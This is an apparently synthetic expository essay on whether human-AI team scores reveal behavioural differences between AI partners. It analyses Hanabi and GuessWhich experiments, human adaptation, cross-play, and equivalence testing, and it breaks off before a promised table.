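# Can the success of human-AI teams show how AI systems differ in behaviour?

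## Team success, AI behaviour and human adaptation

In a human-AI team, people and AI systems work towards a shared goal. The AI may be a partner in a game, a model that draws pictures from a written request, or a chatbot that helps someone decide whether to see a doctor. Researchers often judge the AI by what the team achieves, such as points scored, questions answered correctly or tasks finished. This makes sense for a system that people will use, because a system can do well alone and still be hard to work with.

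People adjust to their partners, so a team can score the same with two AI systems that behave differently. Suppose someone plays a cooperative card game with one AI partner on Monday and another on Tuesday. Monday's partner acts on every hint at once, while Tuesday's leaves hints unused for several turns. The player finds this frustrating, learns to hint earlier, and finishes Tuesday with the same average score as Monday. Someone who saw only the scores would have no reason to suspect that the partners played differently. In a real experiment with the card game Hanabi, *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) detected no score difference between two AI partners, although the participants clearly preferred one of them.

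### Scores, logs and private habits

A *team outcome measure* is a score for what the human and the AI achieve together, such as points, accuracy or tasks completed. A *process measure* captures what happens during the work, such as who did what, who responded to whom, and how often someone ignored help. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses both. It assesses the hypothesis that a team submits, and separately counts the actions of the human members (who are simulated), the actions of all members, and the messages. Human actions divided by all actions gives the human share of the work, which can double while the quality of the hypothesis stays the same.

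*Human adaptation* is a change in how a person acts, caused by experience with a particular AI partner. *Compensation* is adaptation in which the person does extra work, or works around a fault, to maintain the team's result. Tuesday's card player is compensating. A player who learns that a partner treats one hint as permission to play two cards, and so uses fewer hints, has adapted without compensating.

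The person is often adapting to an *idiosyncrasy*, a stable habit of one AI system that a new partner would not expect. Many of these habits come from how the system was trained. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives rewards for good results, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. In *supervised learning*, a program learns from examples that come with the right answer, such as recorded game positions paired with the move a human chose. A program that learns a cooperative game by reinforcement needs a partner to practise with, and the easiest partner to get is a copy of itself, an arrangement called *self-play*. The two copies can settle on any private convention that works, because both follow it.

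*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without talking, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and one is worth 0.9. Two strangers should both choose the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one that stands out. If they picked at random among the other nine, they would match one time in nine, for an expected 0.11 points. Programs that learn by self-play settle on one of the 1-point levers instead. They score the full point with their training partner but fail with programs from other training runs. Their choice among the 1-point levers is purely idiosyncratic, and it lowers their score only when the partner changes.

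The same AI therefore has more than one score. Its *self-play score* is its result with a copy of itself, and its *cross-play score* is its result with partners it did not train with. Some papers, including *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), define cross-play for pairs of independently trained AIs, while Siu and colleagues also count human partners. *Zero-shot coordination* is working with a new partner without practice or prior agreement. Hu and colleagues, who introduced the term, also assume that the partner has prepared for meeting strangers, which is a strong assumption to make about people.

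The two scores can differ greatly. In Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own, give each other a limited number of hints, and can earn at most 25 points. Hu and colleagues tested one program that averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 with programs from other runs of the same method. A stronger self-play program averaged 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with versions that differed only in their training's random seed. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with this stronger program and averaged 9.15. The same people averaged 15.75 with a program that Hu and colleagues had trained to avoid arbitrary codes.

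Twenty games per program is a small sample, and Hu and colleagues call the result preliminary. Still, the stronger self-play program scored about 24, 21 and 9 when only its partner changed. A team score describes the pair, and a program's cross-play score with other AIs can poorly predict its score with people.

### A model with two strategies

Let Y(h, a) be the expected team result when the human follows strategy h and the AI behaves in manner a. "Expected" means averaged over luck, such as the order of the cards. There are two ways to compare AI A with AI B. One holds the human strategy fixed:

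Y(h, A) − Y(h, B)

The other lets the person find the best strategy for each partner:

max over h of Y(h, A) − max over h of Y(h, B)

The numbers in the table are invented. They show that the two comparisons can disagree in either direction.

| Example | Human strategy | Result with A | Result with B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Strategy 1 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| One | Strategy 2 | 12 | 18 | −6 |
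| One | Best for each AI | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Two | Strategy 1 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Two | Strategy 2 | 10 | 16 | −6 |
| Two | Best for each AI | 10 | 16 | −6 |

Human adaptation can hide a difference between two AI systems or enlarge it. In example one, a person who starts with strategy 1 scores 18 points with A and 10 with B, a gap of 8. With practice, the person keeps strategy 1 for A but switches to strategy 2 for B. Both teams then score 18, so the gap falls to 0 although neither AI has changed. In example two, strategy 2 might be the habit of asking follow-up questions. A gives the same answer whatever the person asks, so the score with A stays at 10. B makes good use of the questions, so the score with B rises from 12 to 16, and B's lead grows from 2 points to 6.

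Which of these happens depends on how much people gain by adapting to each system. In example one, they gain nothing with A and 8 points with B, which closes B's 8-point deficit. In example two, they gain nothing with A and 4 points with B, which was already ahead, so B's lead grows by 4 points. If people gained equally with both systems, the gap would stay the same, however much their behaviour changed.

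Adaptation cannot hide every difference between AI systems. Suppose A beats B by at least 3 points under every strategy. A person could use the best strategy for B with A and score at least 3 points more, so A must still lead by at least 3 points after practice. Adaptation can remove the gap entirely only if B does at least as well as A under some strategy. Example one meets this condition because B is 6 points ahead under strategy 2.

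The gap between the AIs' average scores can be zero even if nobody adapts. In example one, if three sevenths of the participants start with strategy 1, four sevenths start with strategy 2, and nobody switches, both AIs average about 14.6 points. A larger sample only makes the estimate of zero more precise. To find the difference between the AIs, the researcher has to know which strategy each person used.

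### Effort

Y does not include the person's effort. Let c(h, a) be that effort, measured in the points the person would give up to avoid it. Suppose that in example one strategy 2 takes 3 points more effort than strategy 1. Practised teams score 18 with either AI, but the result is worth 18 to the person with A and 15 with B.

Suppose the extra effort of strategy 2 is equivalent to losing 9 points. Switching to it with B would add only 8 points to the score, so a person who takes the effort into account does not switch, and the 8-point gap remains. The same two AIs can therefore look equal when participants are keen and unequal when they are tired or badly paid.

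Hockey's compensatory control model, a theory from the psychology of stress and fatigue, describes a similar trade-off. When demands rise, people put in extra effort to protect the main task, and the damage appears elsewhere. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* lists some of these "latent decrements": worse performance on side tasks, a retreat to less effortful ways of thinking, changes in mood, and breakdowns in teamwork. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* describes the effects as a loss of comfort and good mood. Applying the model to AI partners is an extrapolation. But because effort is a limited resource in the model, people can protect the main task only temporarily, so two AIs whose teams perform equally well in a one-hour session might not do so over a working week.

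Researchers usually measure effort by asking people how hard they worked. The NASA Task Load Index is a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In *NestRL* (2026), people who have played with an AI partner answer the question "How hard did you have to work to accomplish your level of performance?" on a seven-point scale.

Another way is to count the person's time. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab proposes a "centaur production function", Y = f(K, L), with a separate f for each AI model. K is the computing or token budget and L is human time in minutes. This formula would distinguish an assistant that needs ten minutes of a person's attention from one that needs thirty for the same result. It would not distinguish ten strenuous minutes from ten easy ones. It also has no term for what the person does with the time, which is the h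 in Y(h, a).

### Three questions about two AIs

People discussing human-AI teams often conflate three questions: whether two AIs behave differently, whether one is more useful to a practised user, and whether one is more useful to a newcomer. The second question compares the best results people can reach with each AI, while the third compares results under whatever strategy the newcomer starts with. In example one, the AIs behave differently and are equally useful to a practised user, but one is 8 points better for a newcomer who starts with strategy 1.

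Team scores from people's first games can show which AI works better with newcomers, and scores from people who have stopped improving can show which works better with practised users. Researchers can't tell from either set of scores whether equally successful AIs behave alike. Unequal scores are more informative. If participants are randomly assigned to AIs and know nothing about them beyond what they see them do, a reliable difference in scores must come from some difference in the AIs' behaviour, although the scores don't identify what that difference is.

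Identifying a difference in behaviour requires measuring the behaviour itself, which Fukushima and Puphal (2026) do for Hanabi in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*. The common method is to swap partners and see how far the score falls. A fall shows that the old partners shared a convention, but not what the convention was or when they used it. Fukushima and Puphal instead examine every card that a player puts down. They use the hints so far and the cards in view to compute the exact probability that the play will fail if hints mean only what they literally state. They then subtract the actual failure rate from the average predicted rate. The difference, which they call the convention gap, is positive when players fail less often than the literal information predicts.

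The convention gap and the score can rank players in opposite orders. Fukushima and Puphal compared games between people on a public website with games between AI agents that had learned to read more into each other's moves than the literal hint. The AI pairs scored higher (24.16 points against 18.52), but the people had the larger convention gap (26.2 percentage points against 21.7). Much of the human lead in convention gap came from using a hint about one card to tell the partner something about another, a habit that none of the agents had learned.

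The paper acknowledges that the measure has limits. A partner who simply hints at playable cards also produces a positive gap, and positive and negative gaps in different situations can cancel out. The human players came from a community that teaches its conventions, so they are not typical. No person in these data played with an AI. Only the method of comparing play with an exact baseline, situation by situation, carries over to mixed teams.

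### The proposal to evaluate teams

In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose that the whole field judge AI by team results, measuring how much more effectively a person can reach a goal with the AI than without it. They object to machine-learning researchers' convention of considering a problem solved once an AI working alone beats a human baseline. Benchmarks steer development, they argue, so benchmarks of this kind steer it towards replacing people. These benchmarks also don't reward abilities such as asking a clarifying question, admitting uncertainty, or helping a person learn. Kulveit and colleagues cite a finding by Bansal and colleagues that the most accurate AI can produce a less useful team than a less accurate one, because people struggle to predict what a complex model will do.

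Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) made a similar case a year earlier in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, using the name "centaur evaluations". Kulveit and colleagues say the two papers differ in emphasis. By their account, Haupt and Brynjolfsson want an economy in which human labour stays relevant, while Kulveit and colleagues also expect team evaluation to produce AI with better social abilities.

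Neither aim requires describing how one AI's behaviour differs from another's. If the purpose is to reward systems that help people, the questions about practised users and newcomers are the right ones, and a measure of team outcomes provides much of what is needed. But the team result is misleading if someone reads it as a description of the AI.

Kulveit and colleagues do not rely on the outcome alone. They sort their proposed metrics into three groups:

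- Team task performance covers the quality and novelty of the result, the time and resources spent, and stability across conditions.
- Human-centric outcomes are satisfaction, learning, mental effort, a sense of control, and whether the person relies on the AI when that is warranted.
- Collaborative fluency takes in communication overhead and turn-taking, shared understanding, responsiveness to the partner's needs, and recovery from mistakes and misunderstandings.

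The fluency group holds most of the process measures. Mental effort, in the human-centric group, is the cost that Y omits.

One objection they consider is that good collaboration is subjective and harder to quantify than accuracy. They reply that researchers can translate parts of it into observable behaviour, such as how often partners catch errors, and that psychology and human-computer interaction research already have validated questionnaires for satisfaction, mental load and trust. They think combining these measures with task results would give a comprehensive view.

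The part of the reply about questionnaires has some support. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents two scales, one for perceived cooperativity and one for the perception of being a team, developed and validated on data from three studies with 409 participants. But questionnaires measure what people think of the work, which can differ from what happened. People's responses to an AI can also change at different rates. In *Out of sync* (2026), a five-week study of groups with an AI teammate, participants' adjustment of their language to the AI, their ratings of it and their view of the team's collaboration changed on different timescales. Participants gave the AI low ratings for helpfulness even as their view of the collaboration improved. A researcher who used only one of these ratings, from a single week, could have reached either a favourable or an unfavourable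 conclusion.

How to measure behaviour is less settled, as Kulveit and colleagues concede. The established instruments need surveys, trained observers or participants who think aloud, and none of these scales to a leaderboard with hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries. Measures taken from logs would scale, but they write that one must know such a measure is valid before optimising an AI against it. They expect good team benchmarks to create an incentive to solve this problem. They may be right, but that doesn't help anyone decide which log measures to trust now.

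They treat human variability as a separate objection. People differ in skill, motivation and strategy, which makes results noisy and hard to reproduce. Their remedies include having each participant work under several conditions, using adequate samples, and testing directly how well an AI adapts to different users. They single out skill at working with AI as an important confounding variable and suggest that researchers start by learning to measure it. That is good advice, also because example one shows that differences in strategy can change which AI does better, and averaging over more people will not reveal this.

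The evidence that team evaluation is already useful is weaker than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. They cite the Hanabi experiment by Siu and colleagues for "creative breakthroughs" between people and AI, but Siu and colleagues report no such breakthroughs. Siu and colleagues had expected the learning-based partner to outperform the rule-based one and people to prefer it, but the data supported neither expectation.

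Kulveit and colleagues suggest using real software issues from open-source projects as a first benchmark. Participants would work in one of four conditions: human alone, AI alone, human and AI at the same time, or human and AI taking turns. Researchers would record the number of issues resolved, the quality of the code, the time taken, how often and how correctly people accept or override the AI's suggestions, and how well people do without help before and after the session. To compare two assistants, researchers would need to run the AI conditions once with each. They would also need to decide how much practice participants get before the counting starts, which the proposal leaves open. Two assistants could tie on issues resolved because developers had learned by the second hour to rewrite most of one assistant's suggestions. Researchers could detect this by breaking down the overrides by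 assistant and by hour.

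## An image-guessing game with two versions of one AI

In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) tested whether an AI that does better with another AI also does better with people. They built an image-guessing game called GuessWhich, in which people played with one of two versions of a system that answers questions about photographs. The researchers found no significant difference between the versions.

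Both versions of the AI are recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, and later models have long superseded them. *AMIGO* (2026), an image-identification benchmark, places GuessWhich in an earlier line of work on task-specific dialogue models. In a newer guessing test, *When Seeing Is not Enough* (2025), a general model for text and images asks the questions and an automated agent answers them, so no person takes part. The GuessWhich scores can't be used to judge today's assistants, but the experiment is still useful because the paper gives enough numbers to check how informative a result of "no significant difference" is.

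### The game and the two AIs

The AI receives a secret photograph, and the player sees a pool of similar photographs that includes it. Both the AI and the player get a one-sentence caption of the secret photograph, written by a program. The player makes a first guess from the caption alone. In each of the next nine rounds, the player types a question, reads the AI's answer and picks the photograph that seems most likely. After the ninth round, the player clicks on one photograph at a time, learning after each click whether the guess was right, until the secret one is found. The number of clicks is the secret photograph's rank, so a lower rank means the team did better.

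The supervised version of the AI learned to imitate human answers from a set of conversations in which one crowd worker questioned another about a photograph. The other version began as a copy of it. Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had trained it further in a game between two bots. A questioner bot, which sees only the caption, asks an answerer bot about the image. After each answer the questioner predicts a list of numbers that describes the image. Let ŷₜ be the prediction after round t, y the correct list, and ℓ the distance between them. Both bots then receive the reward

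rₜ = ℓ(ŷₜ₋₁, y) − ℓ(ŷₜ, y)

The reward is positive when an exchange brings the prediction closer to the truth. Over a whole conversation the intermediate terms cancel, so the total is how much the last prediction improves on the first. This reward measures the team's outcome, and both bots get the same number whether the improvement came from a good question or a good answer.

Further training with reinforcement learning improved the pair's guesses. In a pool of about 10,000 images, the secret image ranked roughly 1,000th for the supervised bots and 500th for the bots with further training. Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted to know whether the improvement would carry over to teams of a bot and a person. They tested the answerer because it is the bot that people are more likely to use, for example when a visually impaired person asks questions about a picture.

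### Results with people

The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Twenty-eight workers played with each version. Every worker played one game with each of the same ten image pools, for a total of 560 games. Each earned $5 plus a bonus of up to $3 based on their guesses.

Workers with the supervised version took an average of 6.86 attempts (± 0.53) to find the secret image, and workers with the reinforcement-learned version took 7.19 (± 0.55). A Mann-Whitney test, which compares two groups by the order of their scores, gave p = 0.44, meaning that if the versions did not differ, a gap at least this large would appear in about 44 of 100 such experiments. The workers also rated their AI on a five-point scale for accuracy, consistency, detail, fluency, and understanding of the image and of their questions. None of the six ratings differed significantly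 between versions. Each worker used only one version, so none could compare the two directly.

The paper is inconsistent about a second score, the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank. A hit on the first guess counts 1, on the second 0.5 and on the tenth 0.1. According to the text, the reinforcement-learned version did better on this score, but the table gives 0.27 for the supervised version and 0.25 for the reinforcement-learned one. Neither score differs significantly between the versions, but if the table is right, the supervised version did slightly better on both.

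The game also left little room for the two versions' results to differ. The teams did about 25% better than random guessing, which implies that a random guesser would need a little over nine attempts. With the caption and nine answers, players needed only about 2.3 fewer guesses. No group ranked the pool from the caption alone, so nobody knows how much of this improvement came from the AI's answers.

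Dropout rates might have shown a difference between the two versions. Only 76.7% of the people who started the task finished all ten games, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues discarded the incomplete data. If one version drove more people away, its remaining players would be unusually patient, and the average rank would hide the problem. The paper gives the completion rate only for both versions together.

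### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

The gap between the averages is 7.19 − 6.86 = 0.33 guesses in favour of the supervised version. If the ± values are 95% margins, the margin for the gap is roughly

√(0.53² + 0.55²) ≈ 0.76

This gives an interval from −0.43 to +1.09, so the data are compatible with a small advantage for the reinforcement-learned version, no difference, or an advantage of about one guess for the supervised version.

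The table's caption calls the ± values 95% confidence intervals, but the text calls them standard error margins. The caption is almost certainly right. With 280 games per version, a standard error of 0.53 would require the ranks to have a standard deviation of nearly 9. A random guesser needs nine attempts on average, so the pool holds about 18 images, and ranks from 1 to 18 with an average near 7 cannot vary that much.

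The interval is also rough because it treats all the games as independent. A worker who asks good questions probably asks them in all ten games, so ten games by one person provide less information than one game each by ten people. If lasting differences between workers account for a tenth of the variance in ranks, the margin grows by a factor of √1.9, and the interval runs from −0.72 to +1.38. The shared pools narrow the interval, because both groups faced the same pools and differences in difficulty cancel out. Averaging each worker's ten games and comparing the 28 averages in one group with the 28 in the other would solve both problems, but the paper does not report this analysis.

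Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that a non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small to detect a real difference. He found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant test. No test can show that a difference is exactly zero, but researchers can use *equivalence testing* to show that it is too small to matter.

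To test for equivalence, researchers decide before seeing the data on the smallest difference that would matter, Δ. They then run two one-sided tests, one to check whether the data rule out a true difference of −Δ or lower, and the other to check whether they rule out +Δ or higher. If the data rule out both, the researchers can treat the two systems as equivalent for practical purposes. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. If the interval crosses one of these limits and the ordinary test shows no significant difference, Lakens calls the result undetermined.

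For GuessWhich, the rough 90% interval runs from −0.31 to +0.97. If Δ is one guess, the two versions just pass as equivalent, but allowing for differences between workers raises the upper end to 1.21, and they fail. If Δ is half a guess, they fail either way. One guess is a generous limit, since it is more than two fifths of what the teams gained over random guessing. Chattopadhyay and colleagues set no limit beforehand, and a limit chosen after the results are known can only illustrate the method. With any limit much below one guess, the result is undetermined.

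A firmer answer would have required many more people. By Lakens's figures, a study needs 28 people per group for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence if the true difference is zero and Δ is 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally called a large effect in psychology. In GuessWhich, 0.8 standard deviations is about 1.1 guesses, or more if workers differ consistently. The same chance requires 70 people per group if Δ is 0.5 standard deviations and 191 if it is 0.3.

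When researchers can't base a limit on theory or practice, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has the resources to detect. This is workable, but it gives small studies wider limits, so researchers could count two AIs as equivalent despite a difference that would be too large in a bigger study. For an assistant, it would be better to base the limit on what users would notice or pay for. Isager and Fitzgerald introduce an extension of the procedure called "three-sided testing", and recommend combining it with the ordinary significance test whenever researchers can specify a meaningful smallest effect.

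Even a passed equivalence test would apply only to the number of guesses, not to how the two AIs answer questions.

### Where the earlier advantage came from

Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that progress when AIs play with each other does not seem to predict progress when they play with people. Their experiment shows this only if the reinforcement-learned answerer was the better partner for a bot. They also ran the game with bots as questioners, and the results make it doubtful that it was. The table gives the average rank of the secret image for each pairing.

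| Questioner | Supervised answerer | Reinforcement-learned answerer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Supervised bot | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Reinforcement-learned bot | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The earlier comparison between bots replaced both partners at once, which in this table improves the result from 5.6 to 4.7 guesses, a gain of 0.9. Replacing only the answerer gains 0.3 guesses with the supervised questioner and nothing with the reinforcement-learned one. Replacing only the questioner gains 0.9 or 0.6 guesses, depending on the answerer. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from replacing the questioner, the bot whose role people took in GuessWhich. Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that the choice of answerer hardly affected the four bot teams, but they keep their conclusion about AI progress and people.

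Das and colleagues' account fits this explanation. They report that the reinforcement-learned questioner began to ask what its partner was better at answering. In *Improving Generative Visual Dialog by Answering Diverse Questions* (2019), Murahari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues wrote that the training had not necessarily produced better answers, only a pair "sufficiently in sync" to guess images well. They gave both kinds of answerer the same recorded questions from people and checked how often each ranked the human answer first among the candidates. The reinforcement-learned answerer did so 36.2% of the time and the supervised one 36.1%. This test rewards answers that resemble the human one, which may not be the most useful, but it removes any difference in the questions.

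The reason the questioner improved is less clear, but less repetition probably explains little of the gain. Chattopadhyay and colleagues noticed that the supervised questioner tended to repeat itself. However, Murahari and colleagues found that it averaged 6.57 different questions in ten-round conversations, while the one trained with reinforcement learning averaged 6.70.

The bot results cannot prove that the two answerers are equally good, because the questioner bots may have made little use of the answers. In *Examining Cooperation in Visual Dialog Models*, Mironenco, Kianfar and colleagues (2017) rebuilt the supervised pair and corrupted one source of information at a time. They scored the pair by the percentage of images it ranked below the correct one, so random guessing would score about 50. After ten rounds, the intact pair scored 92.6. Replacing the answers with random words lowered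 the score only to 91.7, and swapping "yes" and "no" changed it by less than 0.3 points. Putting random words in the caption lowered it to 52.5, which shows that the questioner was guessing almost entirely from the caption.

Mironenco and colleagues did not test reinforcement-learned bots. However, *Large-Scale Answerer in Questioner's Mind for Visual Dialog Question Generation* (2019) cites a later report by the original developers, in which conversation removed less than 6% of the error left by the caption alone, for both the supervised and the reinforcement-learned pair. A questioner that barely uses the answers is a poor test of the answerer. People presumably do read the answers, so they would be the better test, but the human comparison is too imprecise to settle the matter.

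The bot teams also beat the human teams, which may be partly because of how Chattopadhyay and colleagues built the pools. They used an image-recognition network to turn photographs into lists of numbers, averaged the lists for each of 80 object categories, and chose the photograph closest to each average as a candidate secret image. The questioner bots guess by predicting the same kind of list, so a bot that predicted a typical picture of the right category would get close to the secret image without learning anything from the conversation, an advantage that human players don't have.

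A better test of whether gains carry over to teams with people would start with a questioner bot that depends on the answers. The researchers would replace only the answerer, confirm that the team improves, and then replace the questioner bot with people. If the improvement disappeared, they could attribute that to the change from bot to human.

### What people asked

Most of the questions workers typed were yes/no questions, such as whether the picture contained a certain object. Questions about colour were the next most common, and questions about number were also common. Some workers typed only a word or a short phrase, such as "people" or "any cars", which saved effort and did not appear to change the AI's performance.

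Chattopadhyay and colleagues offer two explanations for the preference for yes/no questions. Such questions may be the best way to tell the images apart, or people may have learned over several games which questions the AI answers well and adapted to it. The published breakdown combines all ten games and both versions, so it cannot separate these explanations, but a count by game for each version could. If yes/no questions were as common in the first game as in the tenth, players already had the habit when they started. If the share rose with only one version, players were adapting to a difference between the AIs that did not show up in the average rank.

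The habit could also hide differences between the versions even if nobody adapted. A yes/no question leaves little room for one AI to give a fuller answer than the other. Two AIs that are equally useful when asked whether there is a car can still differ in how usefully they describe what is happening in the street. The paper prints two games with the same secret image, one with each version, and both workers found the image within three guesses. Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that the AIs' answers differ, but the workers had also asked different questions.

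### The limit of ten games

Chattopadhyay and colleagues treated familiarity with the AI as a source of bias. On crowdsourcing sites a few workers usually do most of the work, and an earlier study had found that people predict an AI's answers better as they get to know it. A few regulars who played hundreds of games could have raised the score of whichever version they played with. The researchers therefore let each person do the task only once, for ten games. One disadvantage they mention is that the size of the study then depends on how many different people accept the task.

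The limit means that both versions play with equally practised people. It also prevents players from bringing habits learned with one version to the other. Such an influence of an earlier partner on results with a later one is called a *carry-over effect*. The limit is a sensible control for comparing two AIs among near-beginners.

Even with equal practice, players may adapt better to one version than the other, because its habits may be easier to learn. Ten games contain ninety questions, enough for a player to notice that the AI is good with colours and bad with numbers. Chattopadhyay and colleagues plotted the average rank for each game and found about the same result with both versions, apart from a slight advantage for the supervised one in game 5. But each version has only 28 results per game, so a gap would have to exceed about two guesses to stand out. Each game also had its own pool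 of pictures, so a change in rank from one game to another may reflect the pictures as well as practice.

The data end at the tenth game, so they don't show whether further adaptation would close the gap of 0.33 guesses or widen it. To find out, the researchers would have had to let people keep playing with the same version and record their questions and scores. A visually impaired person who used such a system every day would pass ten conversations within the first week or two, so the later scores would matter most to them.

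## Hanabi: equal scores with partners who play differently

Unlike the GuessWhich players, participants in several Hanabi experiments played with two AI partners and could say which one they preferred.

### Hints and conventions

Two players share a deck of 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players build one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards and sees only the partner's hand. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens. Each hint uses one, and each discard or completed pile returns one. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that fits no pile, and the game ends when all three are gone. The score is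 the number of cards in the piles, at most 25.

Suppose the red pile stands at 1, and Ana holds a red 2. Her partner says "red", which points to that card alone. From the literal hint, Ana learns only that this card is red and her other four are not. If the only red card she can see is the 1 on the table, hers could be any of the other nine, and only the two 2s are playable, so she has a 2 in 9 chance of holding a playable card. But if both players follow the convention that a hint at a single card means "play it", Ana plays the card and the team scores.

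A partner with a different convention would misread the same hint. Siu and colleagues note that some copies of the learned agent Other-Play use a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card". If Ana says "red" to get such a partner to play a red 2, it discards its fifth card and keeps the 2, so it seems to Ana that it ignored her. If the partner says "red" because Ana's fifth card is worthless, and the hint happens to point to a red 4, she plays the 4 and the team loses a life.

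*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures this effect in recorded games by comparing how often played cards failed with the literal prediction. When pairs of people on a public Hanabi website played cards that one hint had pointed to, the cards failed 5.5% of the time, against a prediction of 41%. Cards that no hint had pointed to failed 22% of the time, against a prediction of 69%. In a separate set of games between people and AI partners, cards without a hint failed 84% of the time, against a prediction of 72%. These players may have seen signals in the AI's moves that were not there. However, the two groups of people differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that misreading caused the failures.

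A team's Hanabi score depends on which scoring rule researchers use. Under the standard rules, a team that loses its third life gets zero, but some researchers still count the cards in its piles. Fukushima and colleagues found that human-AI teams averaged 3.5 points less than AI-only teams under the standard rule, but 0.4 points more under the lenient one. Siu and colleagues, whose experiments are described next, define the score as the sum of the piles and don't mention a penalty for losing the third life.

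### Two partners and 29 players

Siu and colleagues compared SmartBot with Other-Play. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote, including common human conventions. Other-Play learns by reinforcement, using a version of self-play that makes private codes less useful. During training, the program randomly relabels whatever is interchangeable in the game, which in Hanabi means the colours, so one copy's red may be the other copy's blue. A code such as "red means discard" then fails, and the program has to learn something else. But relabelling can't remove a code that works the same way for every colour, such as "any colour hint means discard your fifth card".

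The 29 participants played a practice game to get used to the interface, then three games with one agent and three with the other. They did not know which agent was which, and the researchers balanced the order across participants. The type of agent had no detectable effect on the score (t(158) = 0.374, p = 0.709). Siu and colleagues did not run an equivalence test, but they found no sign of the advantage they had expected for Other-Play.

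The participants did notice a difference. After both sets of games, they answered eight questions comparing the agents and preferred SmartBot on seven: they liked playing with it more, trusted it more, understood it more, and rated it as the better player, more reliable, and better at understanding both them and the game.

Participants were split on the eighth question, about which agent caused more mental workload. Their comments suggest this was because some had given up on working with Other-Play and so found it undemanding. After it failed to act on several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". A low workload rating can therefore mean either that a partner was easy to work with or that the person had stopped trying.

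The 19 players who rated their own experience above 5 on a seven-point scale gave Other-Play clearly lower marks for teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding than the 10 less experienced players did. The two groups' ratings of SmartBot did not differ significantly. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner makes difficult.

They also report that experience correlated with score in SmartBot games (r = 0.25) but not significantly in Other-Play games (r = 0.19), and take this as support for the same explanation. The two correlations are too close to support it, because with 87 games per agent, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.06.

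Scores rose from the first set of three games to the second (p = 0.009), which Siu and colleagues interpret as people adapting their play. Their statistical model includes interactions, so its coefficient is not the average gain in points. Every participant changed partners between the sets, so the rise can't be adaptation to one particular AI. Practice with the game, or with AI partners in general, would explain it better. The change across the three games with the same agent is closer to what this report calls human adaptation, but it fell just short of significance (p = 0.061). Siu and colleagues report no significant difference in how quickly people improved with the two agents, but three games leave little time to learn a partner's habits.

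### Eight partners and 241 players

In a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) looked for measures of an AI's behaviour that predict, before anyone has played with it, how people will rate it. Each of 241 participants played four games with one agent and four with another, again without knowing which agent they were playing with. The first game with each agent did not count. Participants rated each agent after its games, and the researchers added up six of the answers to get a teamwork rating from 0 to 35.

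The eight agents included SmartBot and Other-Play. RandomBot picked legal moves at random, HolmesBot followed rules and took risks with its lives, and Any-Play learned with an extra reward for varied play. The other three came from *off-belief learning*, a training method that controls how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. At level 1, the agent learns to treat those moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it infers little from a hint beyond its literal content. At level 2, it treats them as the moves of a level-1 partner, and so on. Because the levels build on a fixed starting point, separate training runs tend to produce compatible conventions. Level-4 agents averaged 24.2 points in self-play and 23.9 when paired with agents from other runs.

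The levels produce visibly different play. In self-play games that Fukushima and colleagues simulated, level-1 agents played cards with an average literal failure risk of 7.8% and failed 6.3% of the time. Level-4 agents took a literal risk of 22.3% but failed only 2.5% of the time, because they had learned to read more into each other's moves.

Siu and colleagues measured the behaviour of all eight agents in games between AIs. One measure is *entropy*, which is low when an agent makes the same few moves repeatedly and high when it uses many moves about equally often:

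H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the agent's moves of type x. The 20 types are playing or discarding any of five cards and naming any of five colours or five numbers. An agent that always made the same type of move would have an entropy of 0, and one that used all 20 equally would have about 3.0. A second version uses the 400 possible pairs of a partner's move and the agent's response.

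*Instantaneous coordination* is the mutual information between one player's move a and the partner's next move b:

I = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The measure is zero when the first move does not help to predict the second. It was 0.02 for RandomBot and 0.45 for HolmesBot. A high value means that the partners respond to each other immediately, but the measure does not capture a response that comes several turns later.

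The researchers also counted three kinds of moves that a person could easily judge. Given the information available to the agent, discarding a card that is certain to be playable is plainly bad, and so is playing a card that is certain not to be. Playing a card that is certain to be playable is plainly good, though another move may sometimes be better in the long run.

The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the teamwork rating. RandomBot is so unlike the others that Siu and colleagues calculated the correlations with and without it.

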